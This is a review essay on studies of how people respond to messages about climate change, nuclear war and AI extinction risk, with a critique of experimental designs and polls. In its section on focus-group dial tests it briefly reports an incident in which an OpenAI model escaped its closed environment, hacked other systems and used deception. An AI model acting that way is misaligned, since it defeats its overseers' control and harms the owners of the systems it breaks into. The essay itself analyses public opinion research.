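Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that messages stressing the consequences of climate change may have made planting a few trees seem futile. This would fit Witte's extended parallel process model, in which people who cannot reduce a danger try to reduce their fear.

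A more ordinary explanation is that people ran out of patience. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and someone who has set aside fifteen minutes for a survey has less time left for the number task after a long message. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* reanalyzes the same data and confirms that a cheerful message inviting people to work with their fellow citizens also reduced planting. That message came with 15 questions and seems unlikely to have made anyone despair. Time is probably not the whole explanation, because some of the reductions remained after the researchers adjusted for it. The task also had much more room to show a decrease than an increase, because about half of the comparison group finished all eight pages.

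People who supported more climate policy planted more trees, whichever message they had read. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that people felt they had done their share by endorsing policies or agreeing to post something.

In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (2025), Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues tested the same eleven messages with a task in which helping took no longer than resting. People in six of the countries repeatedly chose between resting for ten seconds, which earned a charity three credits, and clicking boxes quickly for ten seconds, which earned it up to 20. Half the choices benefited a climate charity and half a food charity. Compared with the comparison group, people who received the gloomy message chose to work about 3% more often for the climate charity relative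 to the food charity.

That is the opposite of giving up, but the evidence is weak. The figure is relative, so the message could have produced it partly by making people work less for the food charity. The effect did not appear in the researchers' second measure, which estimated how much each person discounted a reward for the effort it required. Of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the task, only 3,055 remained after the researchers excluded those who misunderstood it or missed more than a fifth of the choices. People who felt that nothing mattered might well have sat through the choices without clicking, and the analysis would then have left them out. Cutler and colleagues think such exclusions may account for some of the disagreement with the tree-planting result.

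Together, the two tasks suggest that one gloomy article has a small effect on costly action, and that the direction of the effect is still unknown. Neither task asked people to do anything political.

### Messages about acting together

Another of the eleven messages described collective efforts that had worked, such as the international action that helped restore the ozone layer and the protests that led five American governors to build a charging network for electric cars. This message was the closest in the experiment to an attempt to raise collective efficacy. The table compares the effects that Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues report for it and for the gloomy message.

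| Outcome | Gloomy message, liberals | Gloomy message, conservatives | Collective success, liberals | Collective success, conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | No reliable change | No reliable change | Higher | Higher |
| Policy support | No reliable change | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Tree planting | Lower | Lower | No reliable change | Lower |

The message about collective success did better than the gloomy one, but it didn't lead participants to plant more trees. Perhaps tree planting was the wrong thing to measure, since participants planted trees by looking for odd digits, and reading that protests change policy gives a person little reason to do that.

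Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, measured actions closer to those campaigns want. They randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to read one of 17 messages or none. The message that did best overall described successful climate campaigns, told readers that acting would make them happier and more connected to others, and asked them to write about such experiences. It raised public advocacy, such as joining a mailing list or agreeing to attend a march, by 10 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 12), and political advocacy, such as signing a petition or writing to a representative, by 6 points (4 to 8). Further analysis suggested that stronger efficacy beliefs explained most of the effect, though the message worked better than versions containing only efficacy or only positive emotion.

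A different message combined frightening predictions with solutions and an appeal to fairness. Advice based on health research would favour that combination, but the message did less well. The experiment can't show that fear weakened it, because no message contained the threat alone and the two messages differed in many other ways.

Much of what Goldwert and colleagues counted as advocacy was a promise. In the comparison group, which read no message, 65% were willing to commit to a climate march, far more than ever turn up to one. The researchers therefore looked separately at two things people did, writing a letter and donating. About 41% of the comparison group wrote a letter, which the researchers delivered to the person's representative. A message presenting climate action as patriotic increased letter writing most, raising the odds by 27%, or from 41% to about 47%. Donations rose most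 after an appeal to keep America's nature pure. Among Republicans, the same appeal raised a combined score for donating and promising to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels. The message that raised collective efficacy had the largest effects on the broad measures, but appeals to identity and morality had larger effects on letters and donations. That makes some sense if, as in the letter example, a person's reasons for acting on a collective danger are mostly moral.

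Only a quarter of the participants answered a second survey two weeks later, too few to detect effects of a realistic size. Their answers showed no difference between any message group and the comparison group.

Other recent experiments followed people for longer. In one from 2025, *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, participants recorded what they did each day in an app. Those who received moral arguments recorded civic and political actions at a 34% higher rate than the others, which came to at least one action on 18 of the 56 days instead of 16. These actions included looking up information and talking to a friend, and the results depend on participants recording them honestly.

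Longer teaching may do more. In *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026) gave 31 Dutch university students a six-week course of lessons and activities and report increases in advocacy, activism and civic participation. With 27 students in the comparison group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Students who sign up for six weeks of climate lessons are also probably not the people who avoid the subject.

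### *The Day After*

Before climate change, nuclear war was the obvious example of a danger that no individual could remove. Like extinction from AI, it was a catastrophe that most people had heard of and nobody had experienced. In November 1983 American television showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and the suffering that followed. Government officials, campaigners, therapists and teachers argued before it aired about how it would affect viewers, and psychologists questioned people before and after the broadcast.

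The social psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) reviewed these studies, along with surveys going back to 1945, in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. People thought about nuclear war more for several weeks after the film. They became more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own survival, and they reported more hopelessness.

More than a dozen studies found that the film had no effect on views about arms control or defence spending. It also did not change people's sense that they could influence decisions about war and peace. The White House, Congress and the television networks received no flood of letters or calls, though some people rang an anti-nuclear telephone number that appeared on television, mostly to ask for information. Similarly, a 1970 study of a documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki had found that it increased anxiety but did not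 change policy views.

The studies had weak designs. People chose whether to watch, and those who did may have expected the film to upset them. Some samples were national and others were a single class of students, and researchers questioned them anywhere from minutes to months later. The biggest problem is that people who had not watched also thought more about nuclear war afterwards and felt more hopeless. Fiske attributes the rise in attention to the enormous publicity around the film. That is plausible, but it leaves the studies without an unaffected comparison group, so researchers cannot separate the film's effects from those of the publicity or other news that month.

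The lack of political change is also less informative than it looks. About 77% of Americans already favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons by both sides, so the film had few people left to persuade, and it didn't discuss policy or what citizens could do. Hardly anyone was writing to Congress about nuclear weapons before the broadcast, so the studies could not have detected it if the film had discouraged people from writing.

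### Why people who expected a nuclear war did little

Surveys at the time suggest that many Americans thought a nuclear war quite possible. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of one in their lifetime at about a third on average, and people in Chicago put it at about half. Around 70% of Americans thought they had a poor chance of surviving one. Fiske compares the average citizen to a friend of hers with cancer, who believed she had a one-in-three chance of dying but seldom worried about it and went on with her normal life.

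Most people told pollsters that they supported a nuclear freeze but did nothing else about nuclear war, such as writing letters, joining organisations, giving money or signing petitions. Many observers explained this as denial or "psychic numbing", the deadening of feelings about an unbearable subject. Fiske gives more weight to the ordinary facts that nuclear war was seldom on people's minds and that most people do almost nothing political beyond voting, whatever the issue.

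Her comparison of activists with everyone else supports this. Activists' views were only somewhat stronger than the average person's. They stood out because they thought about nuclear war often, for several minutes a day, believed that citizens working together could prevent it, and had friends and family who supported their activism.

Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, are an even better comparison. They believed nuclear war was likely and nobody could prevent it, but thought they could survive it. Activists believed people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive one. Each group acted on the part of the problem it thought it could affect, and survivalists reported little worry even though they expected war.

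These are correlations from surveys, many of them local or of students. Confidence in politics may lead people to join a campaign, but a few years of campaigning probably also builds confidence, and activists tended to be active on other issues too. Fiske's claim that ordinary people had low political efficacy is weaker still. She bases it mainly on a lack of evidence that they expected their actions to matter, which doesn't show that they thought their actions useless.

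In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), her later review for other psychologists, Fiske warns against insisting that people should treat nuclear war differently from other political issues. She also warns psychologists who were active on the issue about false consensus, the tendency to assume that others share one's views. Someone who thinks about a danger every day can easily mistake other people's ordinary inattention for denial.

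## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Until recently, few people thought of AI as a possible cause of human extinction. In 2023, campaigners at the Existential Risk Observatory reported that when they asked people to list three events that might cause human extinction within a century, more than 90% mentioned neither AI nor robots (*Paper Summary*, discussion section).

Researchers have since tested many messages about AI risk, mostly on paid online survey participants. These studies give good evidence of what people believe a few minutes after reading a message, but much weaker evidence of who would have chosen to read it.

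### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this benefits technology companies.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with their opening lines about AI escaping human control, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A comparison group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

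The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a whole point. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms did not fall in either experiment and may have risen slightly.

In the second experiment, however, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop was of borderline significance, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

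These results count against the idea that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about everything else. They are weaker evidence about whether extinction takes attention away from other risks, which is what the critics mostly had in mind. A reader can raise her rating of extinction from 4 to 5 and leave deepfakes at 8, whereas a story about extinction on a newspaper's front page leaves less room for other stories.

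People also rated the impact that existential risks would have if they occurred as roughly equal to that of present harms such as bias and misinformation. They probably did not mean this literally. They may have used the scale to express a general level of concern, or not fully grasped the idea of a catastrophe for all humanity.

### Fear, hope and whether regulation would work

Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford comes closest to testing efficacy. Roniger randomly gave 1,200 Americans one of three articles, or none. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. One article described only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

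The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% gave existential risk the highest rating, seven, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, like the one that approves medicines. The hopeful article raised it slightly more than the others, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Roniger attributes the hopeful article's success partly to readers finding it more believable than the frightening one, and partly to a stronger belief that regulation would work. That belief seemed to matter even more than fear.

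Research on health messages would predict this, but the evidence for it is indirect. Roniger randomly assigned people to articles, but not to beliefs about regulation. Someone who trusts federal agencies will probably think an AI regulator would work and also want one, whatever they have read. To separate the effect of that belief from the effect of trust, an experimenter would have to keep the description of the danger the same and vary only the evidence that regulation works.

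People who felt hopeful were also less likely to support a pause. This makes sense, because someone who believes that others are handling the problem has less reason to demand drastic measures. A message can therefore raise response efficacy for one policy and make another seem less necessary.

The frightening article described a threat without a remedy, a combination that can backfire according to Witte's extended parallel process model. It didn't backfire on any of these measures. Its readers supported regulation and a pause more than people who read nothing, and were slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks in the next six months. But it is easy to say you will look something up, and the studies of genetic testing described earlier found that many more people were willing to be tested in principle than in practice.

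Roniger advises caution about these results, since she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She wrote all three articles herself to keep them comparable, but acknowledges they differ in more than their emotional tone. A better study should test her observation that Republicans already saw AI as riskier than other people did but were less supportive of regulating it. Raising their fear further may therefore not be much use.

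### One victim or many

People tend to respond more strongly to one person in trouble than to a statistic. Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, tested whether this applies to AI risks. They used ChatGPT to draft short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed with AI. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem.

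The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, read one story each and rated their concern before and after. Concern rose after both kinds of story, but only about 0.06 of a point more after those about an individual. A study of this size can detect that difference, but a campaigner might not notice it. The stories about individuals seemed to raise concern more because people found them more vivid. The effect did not come from making the risk feel more controllable, but this is weak evidence about efficacy because the researchers varied the victim and not the remedy.

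The most compelling story was the only invented one, about a future victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. So a writer can apparently make a danger vivid before it happens.

### Warnings that a reader can act on alone

People can act on some warnings about AI on their own. For example, someone who learns that chatbots invent medical facts can check their answers against another source. If a good explanation of a danger naturally produces efficacy, it should do so for warnings like this one.

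Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual one-line disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of using chatbots for health information. Each card described a risk and gave an example of a bad answer. Some participants saw cards about chatbots' general risks and others saw cards about health risks in particular. Half of those who saw cards also learned why chatbots make such mistakes.

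The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the cards about health risks lowered it most. But they did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explaining why the mistakes happen did not change confidence either.

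Participants' written comments suggest why. Many said they would be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. One already knew the risks and so felt no personal concern, but worried about other people.

The effect seemed to depend on what people already understood about chatbots. Participants who did well on two questions about how chatbots work became more confident after seeing the cards, and the others did not. Zhou and colleagues had not planned this as a main test, so the result needs repeating. Lower confidence may be an improvement for some people. Among participants who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about chatbots were the most confident that they could judge when to use one.

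Zhou and colleagues cite Witte's model, but they measured trust and confidence, not avoidance. Their results show that a warning can change a general opinion without changing a particular habit. The warning cards weakened people's preference for a chatbot over a web search for medical questions, but not their preference for a chatbot as company when they were lonely.

### Experts reading arguments

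*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts. In a small randomised experiment within the survey, Severin Field gave each expert one of four readings. The first was by Stuart Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible*, the second was an older essay by Bill Joy about the dangers of several technologies, and the third was a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used for comparison, was a magazine article on AI misuse that did not mention superhuman AI or extinction.

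The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Their views shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and they reacted to Aschenbrenner's scenario much as they did to the magazine article. Field suggests that people may be defensive, or may find it hard to revise their beliefs. One expert complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." This expert read the text and rejected it, which looks more like disbelief than avoidance, although fear could have prompted the same response.

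The experiment was too small to settle much. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. A comparison between two groups of that size will usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, which is twice the average effect of a frightening health message.

### Asking the same people twice

In a cheaper design with no comparison group, researchers ask people a question, show them a message and ask the question again. Alexia Georgiadis used this design for the Existential Risk Observatory in 2023, when the subject was new to most people. She ran ten surveys of 50 Americans or Dutch people, each with a different article or video or a different audience. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate by about five points more than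 articles did.

Some of that rise may have nothing to do with persuasion. People who have just watched a video about extinction can guess what answer the researcher hopes for. People also find it hard to give the same small probability twice. Georgiadis counted participants as affected if their estimate rose and as unaffected if it stayed the same or fell, so random increases would have looked like successful persuasion. If 30 of 100 people changed their answer at random, about 15 would have counted as affected.

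For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

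One of the eleven arguments, that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, was a decoy. It was the third worst at raising estimates of the danger, but people rated it the third most "compelling". They may have been agreeing that AI will make a lot of music, a reasonable view that has little to do with extinction. A message that people call compelling may not change their minds about the question the researcher cares about.

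In the first round, which listed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Testing messages without counterarguments may therefore mislead, because people also hear the other side outside a survey. People also gave much lower estimates when they chose from a list of ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter on the results pointed out that it suggested experts put the danger at around 5%. Many participants had started with a higher estimate, so the experts' opinion gave them a reason to worry less.

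Studies that ask people how much a message changed them report much larger effects. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, one of four short readings and asked whether it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. About 79% said it had. People can become more concerned without changing their estimate of the probability, though participants who have just read a warning may also say yes to be polite. Wilson concludes that public opinion is easy to influence, but the study can't support that because it had no comparison group and didn't measure concern beforehand.

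### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured the effect of a talk and discussion at Harvard. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions. Audience members could answer the same anonymous questions on their phones before and after the event, and 89 of about 180 did both.

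The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up one range. The mean rose from about 50% to 57%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

Newcomers accounted for most of the change, as the table shows. It leaves out the one person who had never heard of the subject.

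| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Well-informed people probably kept their estimates because they had heard the arguments before. Starting near the top would not explain the difference, since the groups began with similar estimates. Similarly, in the pandemic experiment described earlier, another alarming article barely affected people who already knew about the threat. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and women who had just been impressed by the talk might have decided that they had known very little before it.

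The researchers had a stake in the result, since one of them gave the talk, and the study had no comparison group. Forty people answered only the first set of questions. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first set would be about 4 points instead of 6. Their estimates would have had to fall by about 14 points on average to cancel the rise. Some of them may have left because they were upset or unconvinced, and others for unrelated reasons.

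A more serious limitation for the study of avoidance is that everyone in the audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about the risk that AI could kill everyone, so people who could not bear the subject were presumably absent.

### Choosing the best message

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the ones in each set that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

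Messages about jobs ranked first on average, followed by messages about children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. Messages about existential risk ranked last. They were last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six.

This method has real advantages. People tend to rate every message highly when they rate them one at a time, and being made to choose reveals preferences that ratings hide. But it shows only how messages compare with each other. The simplest way to score one is:

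score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

Every set has one best and one worst message, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores add up to zero. Some scores must therefore be negative, even if every message is persuasive.

Suppose that 1,000 people see one message each and researchers count how many sign a petition. The table shows two imaginary results.

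| Message | Signatures if the messages work | Signatures if they backfire |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Jobs | 90 | 40 |
| Children | 85 | 35 |
| Extinction | 70 | 20 |

People who could predict their own behaviour perfectly would rank the messages in the same order in both cases. In the first, the extinction message gains 20 signatures compared with sending no message, so a campaign with nothing better should use it. In the second, it loses 30, so the campaign would do better to send nothing. The ranking can't show which case applies because it has no row for "None".

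People also can't predict their behaviour perfectly, as the popularity of the argument about music suggests. A person who picks a message about jobs may be thinking of a petition about jobs, which would do nothing directly about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that pressure over everyday harms could lead to rules, such as independent audits and safety testing before release, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They accept that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

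The paper concludes that a popular movement focused specifically on catastrophic risks would probably be hard to create and might even be counterproductive. The ranking somewhat supports the first claim but not the second.

They also suggest three possible reasons why extinction messages are unpopular: people push away reminders of death, as terror management theory predicts, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. Their results fit the first explanation badly. Weapons of mass destruction, which are also a reminder of death, did better than existential risk. The theme of children came second, even though it led focus groups to bring up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. The lack of personal experience is a better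 explanation, but the results would look the same if people didn't believe that AI could cause extinction.

### A real incident in place of a quotation

Focus groups can reveal objections that a questionnaire would miss. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups for conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of it.

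The July script supported its claims about catastrophic risk by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the quotations fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked other systems and used deception. Engagious replaced the quotations with this story. Most participants had not heard it, many were horrified, and participants stopped treating the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

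That fits the poor performance of expert opinion in the AI Impacts poll, and the advantage that Ward and colleagues found for vivid stories. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It added an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanising. To show that the incident made the difference, researchers would have to randomly assign people to scripts that differed only in whether they used the incident or the quotations.

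Many of the groups' doubts about policy concerned response efficacy. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men thought American rules would be pointless unless China was bound too, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Conservatives also preferred specific measures, such as a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, to "more regulation" in general.

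In the first round, people supported six such measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds among the wider public, a campaign for those measures does not need to frighten people. Engagious did not test whether the same people would do anything to help get them passed.

### Who could look away?

The table compares what the studies measured and whether participants had a way to refuse or leave the message.

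| Study | Comparison | Measure | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Random groups, one with no headlines | Beliefs about AI's harms and benefits | None described |
| Roniger | Random groups, one with no article | Perceived risk, policy support, intentions | None described |
| Ward and colleagues | Random versions of a story | Concern before and after | None described |
| Zhou and colleagues | Random groups, one with a disclaimer only | Trust and confidence | None, and a five-second delay on each card |
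| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Random readings | Agreement with nine statements | Quitting the survey |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Same people, before and after | Estimated chance of extinction | None described |
| AI Impacts | Same people, before and after | Estimated chance of extinction or disempowerment | None described |
| Wilson | Four readings | Change that people reported in themselves | None described |
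| Kestin and Soares | Same people, before and after | Estimated risk, confidence, priority | Staying at home or leaving early |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Messages against each other | Which would most prompt action | None described |
| Engagious | Two rounds of groups | Reactions to scripts | None described |

None of these researchers set out to measure refusal. Paid participants who quit an online survey usually lose the fee, and most analyses include only people who finish.

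The expert survey comes closest to recording people leaving, because 24 of the 111 participants did not reach its last part. They may have been busy, or bored by the earlier questions. Their leaving would be stronger evidence of avoidance if most of them had been reading the alarming texts. But even if, say, eight of 28 people had left during Aschenbrenner's scenario and three of 28 during the magazine article, the difference could easily be chance.

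Trippenbach and colleagues present some evidence of what people look up unprompted. Google searches for "AI extinction" were very low apart from a rise in May 2023, when leading scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped whenever the news reported that a chatbot user had killed himself. Few searches for a subject could mean that people are avoiding it, but also that they have never heard of it, don't believe in it or have read enough about it in the newspaper.

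### An experiment that would test avoidance

A direct test would start with people who already know about the danger. Researchers could ask a large panel about a dozen possible catastrophes, including AI. A month later they would invite back those who had heard the arguments about AI and thought extinction possible, without mentioning AI in the invitation. This screening would exclude most people who disbelieve the warnings or have never heard them.

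Each person would then choose between two articles that take two minutes to read. One summarises recent evidence about AI risk and comes with a one-dollar bonus. The other is about something dull, such as the history of canals, and has no bonus. Anyone who refuses the AI summary gives up a dollar, which meets the strict definition of avoidance.

Before choosing, people would read a sentence about the AI summary. The researchers would randomly vary whether it promised worrying or reassuring findings, both true, and whether it also promised one specific step at the end, such as a ready-written letter to a representative, with evidence that such letters have an effect. The table shows one possible result.

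| Summary described as | Refuse it, no step offered | Refuse it, step offered |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 35% | 25% |
| Reassuring | 22% | 22% |

People who are bored with AI, or more interested in canals, would refuse both kinds of summary equally often, so the 13-point gap in the first column would measure avoidance of bad news in particular. If offering a step reduced refusal of the worrying summary by 10 points and made no difference to the reassuring one, that would be good evidence that efficacy reduces avoidance. The step could also make refusal more common. O'Brien and colleagues found signs of this when a bad result meant having to make a doctor's appointment. Detecting a 10-point effect of this kind four times out of five would take about 600 people in each of the four groups, or 2,400 in all, which is half the number in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment.

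Two further groups would show how the message affects people who would rather not see it. One group would get no summary and no choice, and the other would have to read the worrying summary. The researchers would then count the letters each group sent over the following month.

Suppose that 30 people in 100 refuse the summary when they can, and that offering it produces seven more letters per 100 people than offering nothing. All seven come from the 70 who read it. If making everyone read it produces only four extra letters, the other 30 must have sent three fewer than they would have without it. The message would then have backfired among avoiders even though it increased the total number of letters. If making everyone read it produces ten extra letters, avoiders respond as well as anyone else, and a campaign should work harder to reach them. This calculation assumes that having a choice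 doesn't change how people respond to what they read.

The people who most want to avoid the subject might abandon the survey as soon as they see the word "AI". Researchers should count them as refusing, because dropping them from the analysis would remove people the experiment is meant to study.

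## Surveys of what the public believes and does about AI risk

In September 2026, warnings that AI could kill everyone made headlines, so Americans heard them outside an experiment. On 8 September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Within days the heads of both companies called for slower development, while President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. From 13 to 15 September the London polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for the news outlet POLITICO. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity.

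SmarterArticles summed up what the public then did as "Nothing happened." Whether that is right depends on what one measures. A person can believe AI is dangerous without worrying much about it, or worry about it less than about her rent. She can doubt that anyone can control AI and still write to her senator. Pollsters measure these things with different questions, and a high figure on one is weak evidence about the others.

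### Belief

The table shows three polls that asked roughly whether AI will wipe people out.

| Poll | When | Who | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| POLITICO and Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |

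It is much more likely that the questions measured different things than that belief halved in eight months and then more than doubled in three. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty might well call that a moderate risk, given the stakes, but wouldn't call extinction likely. The POLITICO figure also combines the 17% who thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, the 20% who called the risk significant and the 26% who called it moderate. Without the last group it is 37%. At the other end, Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

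The 17% figure is hard to take literally. If one in six Americans were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, one would expect the subject to dominate their lives. Some respondents probably chose the strongest answer to show alarm, as people may have done in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

SmarterArticles treats the September figure as a rise in belief caused by the warnings. That may be true, but showing it would require asking the same question before and after them. Quinnipiac University did repeat one question, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In late September it reported that 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. This is weak evidence about belief in extinction risk because the question was about daily life, but it gives no sign that the warnings made people more negative about AI in general.

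### Worry

In a Quinnipiac poll, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. The phrase "could potentially threaten" is easy to agree with. When YouGov asked people whether they were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, without naming one, 41% were concerned and 45% were not.

The polling company YouGov has asked about AI and the end of humanity since 2023, when it found 46% of 20,810 adults concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the best evidence of change since then. Concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% three years later, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The September warnings can't account for all of a three-year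 rise, and YouGov (2025) had already reported an increase since March of that year.

People who worry about AI mostly worry about how humans will use it and what it will do to jobs. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier.

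Far fewer people expect to lose their own job. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete. That is seven points more than a year before, but about a third of the share who expect job losses in the country as a whole. The two questions differ, since one asks about AI and everyone's jobs and the other about technology and the respondent's own job. Even so, if most people think job losses will happen to others, they may think of extinction in much the same way, as a fact about the world that doesn't affect their daily lives.

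### Rank

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. In July 2026, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living (Gallup, 2026). The category that would include AI, "advancement of computers/technology", reached 1% in April but stayed below 0.5% in every other month from January to July. In a sample of 1,200, 0.5% is about six people, although respondents could name more than one problem. Gallup's interviewers may have filed some worries about AI under unemployment, but only 1% named that in July, so there can't be many of these. The July interviews ended seven weeks before the resignation, so they provide a baseline for September but don't measure the reaction.

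SmarterArticles relies on another Gallup question, from March, which asks how much people worry about each of 16 problems. Gallup's staff chose the list and left out AI, and respondents could not add to it. AI's absence therefore doesn't support the essay's inference that Gallup had found no sign of people volunteering it. The same people might have ranked AI third or sixteenth if it had been listed. The question also doesn't show people's priorities. Word & Brown's *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds* (2026) notes that a majority worried at least somewhat about all 16 problems.

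Jain's poll is more useful because it asked the same people about both belief and priority. Voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction were hardly more likely than others to call it a top issue. About 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but 25% thought so without putting AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely. Overall, 6% of voters put AI in their top two, so the other 4% came from the 73% who didn't think extinction likely, or about one in 18 of them. These figures are rough because of rounding, and the true share among those who thought extinction likely could be from 4% to 11%.

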